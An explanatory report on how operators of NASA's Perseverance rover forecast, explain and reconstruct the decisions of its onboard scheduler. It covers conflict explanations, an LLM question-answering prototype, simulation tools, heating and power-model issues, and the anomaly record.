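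The rover plan has five desired properties: the long drive, the remote science, the atmospheric observation, the imaging and the battery reserve. They produce two minimal conflicts:

- The long drive, the remote science and the battery reserve can't all hold, because the two activities leave the battery at 59 per cent.
- The long drive, the remote science, the atmospheric observation and the imaging can't all hold, because they need 285 minutes.

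A correction must remove at least one goal from each conflict. There are four ways to do that without giving up more than necessary:

| Give up | Time used | Battery left |
|---|---|---|
| Long drive (take the short one) | 225 min | 63% |
| Remote science | 225 min | 61% |
| Battery reserve and atmospheric observation | 240 min | 56% |
| Battery reserve and imaging | 255 min | 56% |

The first row is the planner's original choice. The other three show what has to be cut to allow a longer drive. They also come close to another of Bresina and colleagues' suggestions, to help users weigh trade-offs by showing them qualitatively different plans. For the panorama question, the team could list each part of the panorama as a separate goal to find out which parts fit.

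The software doesn't need the scores to list the trades, and the scientists decide which loss they mind least. That suits the early part of the planning cycle, when, according to Smith, scientists are still working out what they want. MAPGEN's users would have liked to see the options in priority order, but the software can't rank them unless someone supplies the priorities.

It also covers only the goals on its list. If the team gave up the battery reserve and shortened the remote science by 15 minutes, the long drive and everything else would fit. The table omits this option because "45 minutes of remote science" wasn't one of the goals. The conflicts contain only the names of goals, so an operator would also need something like Crosscheck's display to learn that one conflict is about energy and the other about time.

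The number of conflicts and corrections can grow exponentially with the number of goals. In a test problem that Fouilhé and colleagues used, 19 goals produced 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. No one could read that many during a planning shift, so a person or a program has to choose which ones to show.

Reporting a conflict also means claiming that no plan can achieve all the goals involved, and Fox and colleagues note that planners are typically poor at proving this. If the software treats a failed search as proof, it may report a conflict between compatible goals. A non-backtracking scheduler would be especially risky, because it can drop an activity that would have fitted if it had placed the others differently.

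### How close the methods are to mission use

The tests of these three methods used research problems, not a mission's own planner. Krarup and colleagues included a benchmark about planning crew days on the International Space Station, and both Fox and Chakraborti used rover problems. Crosscheck, by contrast, is part of Perseverance's ground system, but it explains only why activities failed.

Contrastive explanation looks the easiest of the three to add to an existing mission, because it reuses the mission's planner and needs no record of what operators believe. Smith expected demand for it beyond rovers. Astronauts carry out space station plans themselves, may have their own questions about them, and don't readily put up with obvious inefficiency.

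### Asking in plain language

Operators might find it easier to type "can we take the long drive?" than to pick a formal question from a menu. Fouilhé and colleagues built a prototype that uses language models for the wording and conventional software for planning and calculating conflicts. One model identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns, the conflict software computes the answer, and another model puts it into words. All the models were copies of GPT-4.1-mini, which the team chose for its balance of speed, cost and reasoning ability.

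This division keeps the language model from inventing the plan, but the model can still misread the question. In this system, a "can" question asks whether a goal fits without giving up anything the plan already achieves. For the long drive, the answer is no, whereas a "how" question would bring up the three trades in the table. An operator who types "can we take the long drive?" may want to know what the drive would require, and a plain "no" could end the discussion too soon. The model that writes the reply also receives the corrections, so it could mention them, but it isn't guaranteed to.

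Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly selected questions by hand and found that the model had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. In most of the other nine, it asked for unnecessary clarification or treated the question as a follow-up that needed no new calculation. The check did not cover goals that users wrote in their own words, because the team had switched off that function to give all participants the same task. The participants were members of the public planning a family's afternoon, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a rover team's vocabulary.

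Nobody measured whether the replies were faithful to the calculated conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues considered the correctness of a summarised explanation outside the scope of their paper. This is a larger gap than the nine misread questions, because the model selects and condenses the results as well as phrasing them. For the long drive, the reply "drop the remote science" would be true but would leave out two other options. The reply "drop the atmospheric observation" would sound just as reasonable but would be false, because the battery reserve would have to be dropped too.

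Fixed sentence templates avoid this risk by listing exactly what the software calculated, but the list becomes unreadable when there are hundreds of conflicts. A mission that preferred a language model could check each suggestion automatically by removing the goals the model proposes to drop and having the planner plan for the remaining goals. If the model proposed dropping only the atmospheric observation, the check would fail because the battery would end at 56 per cent. The check would not catch a reply that left out a better option.

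## Predicting what the onboard scheduler will do

The schedule that Copilot produces on the ground is partly a forecast, because the Onboard Planner sets the actual times after uplink. To predict those times, operators need to know what makes the rover build a new schedule and how far it can depart from the current one without rescheduling.

### How start times change on Mars

Gaines describes two programs inside the Onboard Planner. The Plan Task builds schedules, which can take tens of seconds. The Plan Controller carries them out and runs about once a second, because operators expect an activity to start within a couple of seconds of its scheduled time.

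The Plan Controller can also change start times without a new schedule, which the developers call flexible execution. If the rover is idle and a future activity could start now, the controller starts it early. If an activity isn't ready at its scheduled time, the controller delays it. If the delay grows too long, the controller cancels the activity (a "veto").

The Plan Task builds a new schedule only after a larger disturbance, such as a veto or an activity that fails, is aborted, or ends significantly early or late.

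The developers first planned to run the scheduler every 6 minutes, with each run taking up to 3.5 minutes (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2021, *Analyzing the effectiveness of rescheduling and Flexible Execution methods to address uncertainty*). That would have produced 80 new schedules over eight waking hours, whereas the Onboard Planner has averaged about 16 per sol. Because it runs less often, the developers could give it priority over the software that navigates during drives, so it responds faster when something goes wrong.

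When the scheduler produces new schedules less often, the order of activities can change less often. But with flexible execution, start times can move even when the schedule stays the same.

### When the first activity ends early or late

Suppose the remote science starts at 12:00 and should take 60 minutes. The drive has to follow it and can start any time from 12:40 to 13:30. The schedule puts the drive at 13:00, and the drive hardware is already warm.

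| Science ends | What the Plan Controller does | Drive starts |
|---|---|---|
| 12:35 | Waits for the window to open, then starts the drive early | 12:40 |
| 13:00 | Follows the schedule | 13:00 |
| 13:20 | Pushes the drive back | 13:20 |
| 13:40 | Vetoes the drive when its window closes at 13:30 | – |

In the last case, the veto triggers a new schedule. The drive no longer fits, so the scheduler drops it along with any imaging that depends on a successful drive. The rover might then go to sleep early, which could save enough charge for an optional observation that evening.

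Ending 25 minutes early or 20 minutes late might also be enough to trigger rescheduling. A new schedule would make little difference here because it would also start the drive as soon as possible.

For most of the window, a science overrun delays the drive by the same amount. But if the science overruns by 40 minutes, the rover doesn't drive at all. An operator who has seen the drive slip by 10, 20 and 30 minutes might expect a 40-minute delay instead.

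Operators can protect against this by giving an activity a cutoff time. Connell and colleagues also describe a "cutoff protection" option that reserves time for the most important activities. If the rover stops the science observation at 13:20 and needs five minutes to clean up, the drive can start at 13:25, though the team may lose the end of the observation.

### How heating and sleep shift the schedule

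Heating makes the drive's start time harder to predict. Suppose the schedule preheats the drive hardware from 12:30 to 13:00. If the science ends at 12:35, the drive still has to wait for the hardware, which might be ready at 12:50 on a mild sol but not until 13:10 on a cold one. An operator would then need to know the temperature as well as when the science ended.

Traditional operations used cautious temperature predictions, which led to more heating than necessary. The Onboard Planner uses predictions closer to the conditions the team expects, then heats for longer if the hardware is colder than predicted and for less time if it is warmer. This saves energy, but the heating on Mars can differ from the approved schedule.

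Activities can share heating, so moving one can also change whether the scheduler keeps the hardware warm for the next activity or preheats it again. Some heaters can run while the rover sleeps, but others can run only when it is awake, so a change in heating may also change when the rover wakes. Gaines calls thermal management by far the most complicated part of the Onboard Planner.

A change at one point in the sol affects the rest of it through the battery's charge. Each new schedule starts from the rover's current estimate of that charge. If the morning's activities finish early and the rover sleeps longer, it has more energy for the afternoon.

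The rover can stay awake because earlier activities used less energy than predicted. The battery charges during sleep, and Waldram explains that the Onboard Planner leaves the computer on to avoid charging past a limit of 99.999 per cent. An operator who expected a nap could therefore find the rover awake with nothing to do.

### Forecasting with Copilot and SSim

Operators get their first forecast from Copilot, which shares the onboard scheduler's core algorithm. But Copilot's schedule is for a sol in which everything goes as predicted, so it can't show how the rover would respond to a late activity.

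The team then runs SSim, a simulator based on real flight software modules. It has used SSim since landing, at first for fixed sequences. Connell and colleagues describe what it does with an onboard plan:

1. It takes the rover's latest telemetry and projects its state forward to the start of the plan.
2. It checks the file of activities and constraints that the team will send to the rover.
3. It generates a schedule from that file.
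4. It simulates the execution of the schedule, including any rescheduling.
5. It produces output in the same form as the rover's own, which operators can review before uplink.

SSim can reveal flight software behaviour that Copilot may not reproduce. But SSim still has to use predictions of the rover's state, whereas the rover has measurements or estimates of its current state.

| | In SSim | On the rover | What can differ |
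|---|---|---|---|
| Durations | Predicted | Known as each activity ends | When the rover reschedules |
| Battery charge | Predicted | Estimated on board during the sol | Which activities have enough energy |
| Temperatures | Predicted | Measured | When heating starts and how long it lasts |

So even an exact copy of the scheduler could give the wrong schedule. If the remote science in the example took 28 per cent less time than planned, as Curiosity's activities did on average, it would end at about 12:43 instead of 13:00. With the hardware already warm, the rover would start the drive then, 17 minutes earlier than in the simulation.

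Waldram says that far more of the mission's problem reports on the new system came from issues caught on the ground, including with SSim, than from issues on the rover. This is good evidence that the checks find mistakes in plans, but it doesn't show how closely the simulated start times match the real ones, and neither talk gives a figure for that.

### One simulation or many

Monte Carlo simulation repeats a simulation many times with randomly chosen durations to show how much the schedule might vary, which a single run can't do. For the science and the drive, the drive might start early in 800 of 1,000 runs, late in 180 and not at all in 20. An operator could then decide whether a 2 per cent chance of losing the drive was acceptable.

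JPL developed a technique of this kind for Perseverance. According to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022), it could estimate how a plan might unfold and help set the order in which the scheduler considers activities. The paper also describes a display to help operators understand the range of possible outcomes. In April 2022, the technique and the display were still prototypes, and the mission had not chosen its tools.

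The display came from Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization*. They argued that people will adopt an automated system only if they gain an intuition for how it decides and trust it to carry out the plan. The display was meant to show how much a schedule's execution could vary and how uncertain it was. Preliminary results suggested that it made operators more confident in the scheduler and more likely to adopt it. But operators can become more confident without getting better at predicting what the scheduler will do. If the simulations show that a plan often goes wrong, a good display should make operators less confident in it.

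Hazelrig and colleagues report that the mission's original idea was to "simulate the multiverse" of possible outcomes and guard against the bad ones before approving the plan. The team later decided to simulate only the most likely case, send the plan, and react to any problems that actually occurred.

One difficulty with the original idea is the number of possible outcomes. If each of 16 activities can end early, on time or late, there are 3<sup>16</sup> combinations, or about 43 million. Monte Carlo simulation needs only a sample of these, but finding rare problems can still take many runs. If a problem occurs in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, so it takes 299 runs to have a 95 per cent chance. Someone then has to study the bad outcomes and decide which ones justify changing the plan, all within a shift of about six hours.

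Hazelrig and colleagues give a different reason for the mission's choice. They say the rover's normal work rules out most of the variation. Three instruments share the mast and its heating. Three others share the turret at the end of the arm, and the rover can't use the mast while it places that turret. The team uses most of the cameras only in daylight and doesn't drive the rover blind at midnight. The operators' own time windows and ordering constraints narrow the possibilities further. Hazelrig and colleagues say the timeline is generally enough to show how the sol will go, even if some activities change order.

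The team also has no time to prepare several different sols' worth of science, so it doesn't allow a plan to branch into very different outcomes. For example, the rover won't drill a rock instead of making a planned drive.

If the forecast is wrong, other safeguards protect the rover. Gaines notes that the Onboard Planner works under the same flight software checks that guard against human mistakes. It can start and stop command sequences the team wrote, but it doesn't operate the instruments directly or control the communication windows.

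These are good reasons to expect a safe and broadly familiar sol, but weaker reasons to expect the exact schedule in the simulation. If each of 16 activities independently has a 95 per cent chance of going as forecast, the chance that all 16 do so is only 44 per cent, though that is still the most likely single outcome. The safeguards also can't recover a missed observation, and the team takes longer to react when a plan covers several sols. A delay that hardly matters for a weather observation could be a serious problem for images the team needs for the next day's planning.

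The forecast also depends on models that the mission team knows are imperfect. Limitations in the existing software and hardware forced the developers to use workarounds for heating. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, these workarounds reduced the thermal margins, sometimes to below zero, and operators can't see any of this. The rover can therefore seem to break the laws of physics. The team was also using three power models that it had not reconciled.

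Running more simulations would not solve this problem by itself. If all 1,000 runs use the same wrong temperature model, they could all predict the same wrong start time. Monte Carlo simulation can show the effect of uncertainties only if they are in the model, so it would miss the effect of a workaround that someone left out.

According to Chien, the Onboard Planner had covered over 700 sols by December 2025, so the team can work without simulating every outcome, at least on a rover whose routine it knows well. JPL researchers have continued to develop tools that use Monte Carlo simulation to predict outcomes for future autonomous spacecraft.

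### From a fixed order to a flexible one

The mission also made forecasting easier by giving the scheduler fewer choices in the first release, SP1, introduced in October 2023. Waldram compares an SP1 plan to an accordion. Activities could take more or less time and start early or late, but they stayed in the same order.

Connell and colleagues explain that the ground software automatically added constraints to every plan to keep the Onboard Planner from using its full capabilities. Some constraints fixed the order of activities and reduced how many could run at once, and others limited how far an activity could move. The constraints took extra work to develop, but Connell and colleagues thought the work was worthwhile because the constraints helped build trust and let the team test the system in stages.

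The second release, SP2, allowed the scheduler to reorder activities within the operators' constraints. It could also add optional activities.

Suppose a plan contains the remote science, the drive, the imaging and a 10-minute atmospheric observation. The first three have to run in that order, but the observation can run at any time between 12:00 and 16:00. Under SP1, the ground software might fix its place after the imaging. Under SP2, it could go in any of four places. If the science ends at 12:35 and the drive has to wait until 12:50 for its hardware to warm up, a new schedule could put the observation in the gap. The rover would make better use of its time, but an operator who expected the observation in the late afternoon would be wrong by hours.

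SP1 saved energy mainly by letting the rover finish early and go to sleep. That energy helped on later sols, but the rover couldn't use it for more work on the same sol. Waldram reports that once the team trusted the system, lifting the SP1 restrictions became the team's highest strategic priority, apart from critical bug fixes and procedure updates. By May 2024, the mission was using all the capabilities it wanted.

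The Onboard Planner can lengthen drives, but this makes it harder to predict where the rover will stop. Operators often want the rover to drive as far as it can before a cutoff time. If earlier activities finish sooner than expected, the drive can start sooner and last longer. The next day's starting point therefore depends partly on how long the previous morning's science took. Gaines reports that the Onboard Planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, including 75 metres on one drive.

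The mission never switched on some of the Onboard Planner's features. One, switch groups, would have let the rover choose between versions of an activity that used different amounts of resources. Another would have let operators specify a preferred time within an activity's window. Waldram says the team judged that such features would not be useful enough to justify the effort of testing and supporting them. Leaving them out also gave operators fewer behaviours to learn.

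### Protecting brittle plans

A plan is brittle if a small change in conditions can make the rover drop an activity. Heating often makes plans brittle. Suppose an instrument has to start between 9:50 and 10:00 and needs a 45-minute preheat. If the rover wakes and starts heating at 9:10, the instrument is ready at 9:55. On a colder morning, the preheat takes 55 minutes, the instrument isn't ready until 10:05, and the rover drops the activity.

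The ground software can protect the activity with a synthetic activity, an extra entry in the plan that makes the rover wake up and start heating earlier. Hazelrig and colleagues compare it to a shock absorber. If heating starts at 8:50, the instrument will be ready by 9:45 even if the preheat takes 55 minutes. But the rover uses more energy on an ordinary morning, because it has to stay awake and keep the instrument warm until 9:50.

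Operators could make this correction by hand, but Hazelrig and colleagues found that tedious. To apply it consistently, everyone on the team would have had to learn in detail how the flight software handles heating, and they describe training people to do that as "a nightmare". They preferred to automate the correction so that operators didn't have to think about it.

The ground software also adds protective constraints that keep incompatible activities out of communication passes and stop activities from running when their mechanisms are too cold. Connell and colleagues present these constraints as a way to make the system easier to use and more visible. Visibility matters because an automatic correction can be puzzling. For example, an operator may wonder why the rover wakes up at 8:50 for a 9:50 activity.

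### "As early as allowed"

Hazelrig and colleagues recommend teaching operators that nine times out of ten, an activity starts as early as allowed. This is the most useful forecasting rule. It needs no simulation and applies even when an early start wastes energy.

The rule follows from the scheduler's default, which is to aim for the start of the window. This default always applies because the mission doesn't use preferred times. The scheduler doesn't compare the energy needed at every possible start time. Suppose an observation can start at any time from 9:00 to 15:00. At 9:00, it needs an hour of preheating that uses 150 watt-hours. At noon, it needs only 15 minutes of preheating that uses 30 watt-hours. If the battery can support the observation at 9:00, the rover will normally start it then.

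An experienced operator might expect the rover to wait for warmer conditions. Hazelrig and colleagues warn that such operators may be surprised by how "dumb" the system is, and could lose enough trust to want the old fixed sequences back. Operators who know the rule can use it to their advantage, for example by opening the window at noon instead of 9:00 to save energy. Hazelrig and colleagues also favour having ground software find a more efficient time within the window and encode it in a form the rover can use.

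When one activity has to follow another, the rule determines its position in the sequence but not its exact time. An operator can predict that the drive will start as soon as the science ends and the hardware is warm. To predict the clock time, the operator also has to predict how long the science will take and what the temperature will be.

The ground software may also have to combine several windows into one. It originally allowed only the times common to all of them, so the mission would not break a promise to any science or instrument team. The teams found this too restrictive and accepted a looser method that was easier to use and should still work 99 per cent of the time. The combined window may therefore start at a different time from the one an individual scientist entered.

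The "nine times out of ten" figure is training advice, and Hazelrig and colleagues don't report a count behind it. Even if it is accurate, most plans would still contain some surprises. According to Waldram, the rover had executed 7,810 requested activities in 257 plans by 29 January 2025. That is about 30 per plan, so the rule would be wrong about three of them on average, and operators couldn't use it to work out which three.

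### Optional activities that weren't supposed to fit

Operators have learned that the ground power model's forecasts tend to underestimate the rover's battery charge, because the model assumes more idle time than the rover usually has. The team uses the extra charge by marking some activities as optional, since the ground model doesn't count the energy those activities use.

For example, the ground model might predict that the battery will be at 43 per cent at 15:00. An atmospheric observation would use 5 percentage points and take the battery below its 40 per cent minimum, so it doesn't seem to fit. On Mars, the science and the drive finish early and the rover sleeps for longer, so the battery is at 52 per cent and the observation runs.

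Hazelrig and colleagues report that optional activities tend to run even when the ground model shows no energy for them. Waldram writes that the atmospheric observations "overwhelmingly" fit, although neither talk gives a success rate. In one case, the scientist was delighted when the rover recorded a movie of dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

An operator who knows about this bias can predict optional activities better than the ground model does, even without being able to explain any particular schedule. But this works only while the bias lasts. Waldram suggests reconciling the power models so that the mission can use more of the energy it saves. As the ground forecasts improve, an optional activity that doesn't seem to fit will be more likely to stay out of the schedule, and operators will have to stop assuming that it will run.

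## Finding out afterwards what the onboard scheduler did

When operators set every command time in advance, they could usually tell from the approved plan when an activity ran. Connell and colleagues say the mission considered that plan sufficient for understanding what the rover did during a sol and when. The Onboard Planner's schedule can differ greatly from the approved one, so the team now has to reconstruct what happened from the downlink. They have to do this promptly because the next plan starts from the rover's current state.

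### From the downlink to a reason

The mission has four main aids for this work. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, describe a data file called PlanSummary and a diagnostic tool called test_gen. Connell and colleagues describe two ground tools, SP Dashboard and AutoRML. The team can work through them in this order:

1. Read the PlanSummary, a snapshot of the whole schedule from the rover. It gives the status of every activity, along with the initial and final conditions.
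2. Open SP Dashboard to see how the schedule changed over the sol. It also displays diagnostic data and the settings the team sent for each activity.
3. Use AutoRML to copy the approved plan and change its times to match the latest downlink. The result is the "as-run" plan, which the team can view in COCPIT.
4. If the reason for a decision is still unclear, use test_gen to rerun the rover's scheduling code from the conditions recorded in flight.

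Suppose the team approved a plan with the remote science at 12:00, the drive at 13:00 and the imaging at 15:00. The imaging depends on a successful drive. The downlink contains no images, and the successive schedules look like this:

| Schedule built at | What had just happened | Remote science | Drive | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | The plan started | Set for 12:00 | Set for 13:00 | Set for 15:00 |
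| 12:35 | The science ended early | Finished | Set for 12:40 | Set for 14:40 |
| 13:50 | The drive failed | Finished | Failed | Not scheduled |

The last row is enough to answer the question without a rerun. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes a similar case from tests of the flight software. An engineer made one activity fail, and an activity that needed its success disappeared from the schedule. Two later activities could still run because the first required only that the missing activity had finished or never been scheduled, and the second depended on the first in the same way. The rover's mobility team planned to link its activities this way so that one failure would not stop everything after it from running.

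Now suppose the drive succeeds and ends at 14:40, but the next schedule still leaves out the imaging. The snapshot shows that the imaging is missing and that its dependency on the drive is satisfied, but not which constraint kept it out. An engineer can give test_gen the conditions from the start of that scheduling cycle and follow the scheduler step by step. The tool also reconstructs the rover's projected energy, peak power and resource use. The trace might show that the imaging would have taken the battery to 39 per cent, below its 40 per cent minimum.

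Crosscheck does a similar job for Copilot's schedules, but test_gen has the advantage of starting from conditions recorded on Mars instead of predictions.

### Why the rover doesn't send all its reasons

Every extra file from the rover takes up downlink capacity that the mission could use for other data. Reich and Chien therefore describe a balance between visibility and data volume. They report between 5 and 55 scheduling cycles per sol in flight, with a mean of about 16. Within each cycle, the scheduler goes through many versions of the schedule.

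A complete record would be large. If the scheduler tried to place 20 activities in each cycle, the record would cover 320 attempts on an average sol and 1,100 on the busiest. Each attempt could involve valid intervals for several constraints.

With test_gen, the engineers can recompute the reasoning on Earth from much less data. They can also check the rerun by comparing its schedule with the rover's. If the two differ, the recorded conditions probably leave out something that affected the decision.

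The scheduler runs when a plan starts, when the rover wakes, and about once an hour while the rover is awake, as well as in response to disturbances. A sol with many scheduler cycles therefore did not necessarily have many problems.

### What each product can answer

| Product | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PlanSummary | What had run and what the rover still intended to run | Why the scheduler made those choices |
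| SP Dashboard | When an activity moved or disappeared from the schedule | Whether the event just before the change caused it |
| As-run plan | What ran and when, for comparison with the approved plan | The schedules that the rover made and replaced along the way |
| test_gen | Which constraint blocked a placement | Whether the models behind that constraint were right |

The name "as-run" can mislead because, as Connell and colleagues explain, the downlink contains both a record of what has run and the rover's prediction for the rest of the schedule. If the data left Mars at 16:00, an observation shown at 19:00 is a prediction. The as-run plan also supplies expected loads for power modelling and a starting schedule for SSim, so an error in it could carry over into the next forecast.

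The rerun covers only the scheduling code, but the Plan Controller can start an activity early or late without a new schedule. To explain a drive that began 12 minutes late, the team may also need to check when the science ended and when the hardware had warmed up.

An activity may be missing from a schedule because the scheduler hasn't considered it yet, rather than because of a conflict. To keep each run short, the scheduler considers only some of the waiting activities at a time. In one of Parjan and Gaines's tests, the plan had 20 activities and the scheduler could consider 10 at a time. The first schedule contained those 10, and the second added the next five. An operator who saw only the first schedule could waste time looking for a conflict to explain why the other activities were missing.

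The flight software can also evaluate a condition differently from a person. Suppose an activity may run only if a certain calibration has not been scheduled, and that calibration isn't in the current plan or the two before it. A person would say the condition holds, but the flight software treats any condition about an unknown activity as false, so the activity stays out of the schedule. Parjan and Gaines deliberately tested this rule. Rerunning the flight code should reveal the failed condition, which an operator would not notice from reading the plan.

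### The people who did the explaining

When the Onboard Planner took over in October 2023, the mission created a new role alongside its tools, the Onboard Planner chair, for both uplink and downlink. According to Waldram, the chair was the team's expert on how the planner scheduled and executed activities. The chair helped validate the new uplink and downlink files and was responsible for the as-run plan. One chair, Shreya Parjan, had worked on the test campaign that Parjan and Gaines describe, so she would already have seen some of the planner's odd behaviour.

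The mission intended the role to be temporary, and other engineers took over its duties after about six months. Waldram credits the chairs with bridging the training gap between the old way of working and the new one. An expert can recognise in a minute a known quirk that another engineer might need a rerun to find. That knowledge is easy to lose when the expert leaves, and Waldram doesn't report how well the rest of the team could reconstruct a sol without a chair.

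The mission had prepared the wider team with a "flight school" in July 2023, with seven live sessions and over 10 hours of material. More than 150 staff took part. One session covered the daily downlink work and another covered anomalies. The mission recorded the sessions to train people who joined later.

In August 2023 the team rehearsed the whole cycle by building a plan, running it on a high-fidelity test rover on Earth, and using the resulting data to plan the next sol. One training objective was to understand how the team assesses and interprets results in the downlink, and Waldram lists it as met.

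### The operating record

By 29 January 2025, the Onboard Planner had executed 257 plans over 429 sols. In his talk that March, Waldram counted 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports since October 2023 as related to the new system, including anything that was new compared with traditional operations. None of the 25 forced the mission to stop using the system.

Six of the reports involved activity failures. Waldram divides them by cause:

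- **Heating, 3.5 reports.** The team had new scripts and processes for preparing thermal data. The automation was imperfect, and the manual review it required was prone to error.
- **Flight software, 1.5 reports.** In one case an activity failed to schedule, and the flight software was only partly responsible. In the other, the team activated a plan in an unusual way, through an orbiter's radio link, and a flaw led the rover to reject the plan file.
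- **Ground tools and process, 1 report.**

Sometimes the scheduler could not place an activity at the expected time but found another time for it. Waldram also lists inconsistent power models and errors in the ground model's rules about which activities could overlap.

JPL's other talks give lower totals because they count different things.

| Talk | Date | What it counts | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
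| Gaines | 4 February 2025 | Flaws in the Onboard Planner's flight software | 5 |
| Reich and Chien | 18 February 2025 | Onboard Planner anomalies discovered in flight | 6 |
| Waldram | 19 March 2025 | Anything new in operations under Simple Planner | 25 |

Gaines says two of his five reports involved the loss of an activity, and he describes the same two incidents that Waldram counts as 1.5. Reich and Chien's six may not be the same as Waldram's six activity failures, because most of Waldram's came from heating data or ground work. Reich and Chien also list 59 problem reports from testing, but engineers found those faults before they could affect the rover, so the reports don't belong in a total for flight.

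None of these figures measures how often the schedule puzzled operators. JPL's term for a flight report is "incident, surprise, anomaly", and a surprise enters the record only if someone notices it and decides to report it. The count therefore omits any odd start time that an operator noticed but didn't report.

Two more recent sources report how much the scheduler has been used but don't update the anomaly counts. According to Chien, the rover had executed 11,864 user-requested activities by 25 September 2025, and no anomaly had made the mission return to fixed sequences. An abstract for a talk Chien was due to give in October 2026 extends the record to December 2025, with over 400 plans and over 12,000 activities.

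Records of what ran also let the mission check its expectations. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96 per cent of optional activities executed successfully. This supports the operators' impression that these activities usually run even when the ground model shows no energy for them. The other 4 per cent need not be mistakes, since the rover is supposed to skip an optional activity when it lacks the resources.

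### When the rover seems to break the laws of physics

Heating can make even a correct reconstruction look absurd. Parjan and Gaines explain that the scheduler divides time into 10-minute intervals and assumes the temperature is constant within each.

Suppose the scheduler's figures put a preheat at 50 minutes if it starts between 9:00 and 9:10, and 44 minutes if it starts in the next interval. The schedule then shows the instrument ready at 9:59 if the preheat starts at 9:09, but at 9:55 if it starts two minutes later. No real heater behaves like that, but the schedule follows correctly from the figures.

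An engineer who knows about the intervals can explain this example. The heating workarounds that Hazelrig and colleagues describe are harder to explain, because operators can't see them or the thermal margin they use up.

Suppose some hardware needs 50 minutes of heating, but a workaround leads the scheduler to allow only 40. The hardware is still too cold when the activity is due to start, so the Plan Controller waits. If the activity's window closes during the remaining 10 minutes of heating, the rover drops the activity. The operator then finds that the activity never began, even though the schedule was valid and the heater came on at the right time.

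Even people who know the software well are uncertain about some cases. Reich and Chien note that after an incomplete preheat, it is unclear how much heat has spread through the hardware. When heating continues into a sleep period, control also passes between the flight computer and a separate unit.

It is also difficult to judge a decision afterwards when the three power models have not been reconciled. Suppose the minimum battery charge is 40 per cent and the model aboard the rover predicts 41 per cent at 15:00, so the rover runs an observation. Of the two models on the ground, one predicts 38 per cent, which makes the decision look like a violation, and the other predicts 44 per cent, which makes it look routine.

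The rover's own prediction explains its decision, even if another prediction is closer to the true charge. An engineer could recover the rover's prediction with test_gen, but anyone who compared it with the wrong ground forecast might still conclude that the rover had made a mistake.

### Explanations that leave out the model

For the activity that the rover dropped because its hardware was too cold, "the hardware wasn't warm in time" is a true explanation, and an operator can act on it by widening the window or starting the heating earlier. COCPIT can also start the heating earlier automatically. According to Chien, if a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, COCPIT adds a synthetic activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. This works even if the operator knows nothing about the workaround.

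But the explanation doesn't show whether the morning was unusually cold, someone had entered bad thermal data, or a workaround had shortened the preheat. An unusually cold morning may need no response, while bad data will keep spoiling plans until someone corrects it. An explanation that stops at the blocked constraint leaves the predicted heating time unexamined, so it can make a decision based on a faulty input look sound. This matters because heating accounted for more than half of the activity failures in Waldram's count.

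Hazelrig and colleagues' design rule is that the tools should generally not mislead users and should show them the system's bias so that they can work with it. They also want to spare operators the details of the flight software. These aims are compatible when the bias is steady. If a battery forecast is usually too low, an operator can allow for that without knowing how the power model works. Heating errors are harder to summarise because they can depend on the time of day, the hardware involved and what the rover has already warmed.

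Hazelrig and colleagues say that new kinds of failure with hidden causes can also shake the confidence of even experienced operators, who can't identify them as quickly as a simple command error or fix them as easily. They describe a "sense of helplessness" that people tolerate only because the benefits are so large. Before the rollout, the mission's criteria for abandoning the Onboard Planner singled out heating. The team would probably return to fixed sequences "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". Heating problems did occur, but the team kept the planner.

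In the example of the cold hardware, a more useful explanation would compare the 40 minutes the scheduler allowed for heating with the measured time of 50 minutes. The operator still wouldn't know where the 40-minute estimate came from, but they would know that it was wrong, that widening the window wouldn't fix the estimate, and that the thermal team should look at it before the next plan.

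## Testing whether explanations improve operators' predictions

An operator who learns that the scheduler allowed 40 minutes for a 50-minute preheat can explain why the rover dropped yesterday's activity, but may not predict tomorrow's schedule any better. The direct way to test whether explanations improve predictions is to ask spacecraft operators to predict the planner's decisions, giving explanations to only some of them.

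A brief literature search found no test of whether explanations improve operators' predictions. One may exist, because the search did not cover 2025 and 2026 systematically and missions don't publish every internal evaluation. The closest experiments either involved operators without scoring their predictions, or scored the performance of students and online participants.

### Confidence and satisfaction

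*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) reports the study closest to real operations, which took place at JPL. The team was designing ground tools for spacecraft that plan for themselves, a project that JPL describes as building on Copilot and Crosscheck. Six people took part over three days. Four worked on JPL flight projects, and the other two belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario.

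The participants planned observations of Neptune's moon Triton. They learned of an unexpected plume and built a plan to photograph it only if the spacecraft's software confirmed that it was still there. A summary of 10,000 simulated outcomes showed them how the plan might turn out. After the simulated uplink, the researchers made the camera reset partway through the plan, so the spacecraft missed one of its planned images. The participants then had to work out from the downlink what had happened.

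The tools were mock-ups that a facilitator clicked through on request. The researchers recorded the conversations and collected a journal from each participant. They wanted to know whether operators would accept a plan with an uncertain outcome and feel confident explaining it afterwards. The findings were mostly favourable, but the researchers did not score any predictions and had no comparison group without the tools. They had also postponed the uplink tools for explanation and advice, so participants mostly reacted to displays and simulations.

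The discussions suggest that operators would find it hardest to predict where the cutoff falls between activities that will happen and those that won't. The participant playing the autonomy engineer, a member of the research team, said the highest-priority activities would almost certainly happen and the lowest-priority ones almost certainly would not. Nobody could tell where the cutoff lay without running the model. In one simulated outcome, with a 2 per cent likelihood, the spacecraft observed every plume of interest. The scientists discovered this only in the later, more detailed simulations, and one said a team could have spent a month arguing about which observation to give up.

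Castano and colleagues (2023) wrote that a multi-day simulation with operators had "largely validated" the project's tools. They concluded that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions", but they don't report how many interpretations were correct. Vaquero, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, describe their results as qualitative. They report that their goal-entry tool was easy to use and drastically reduced modelling time, and they recommend training people on autonomy early.

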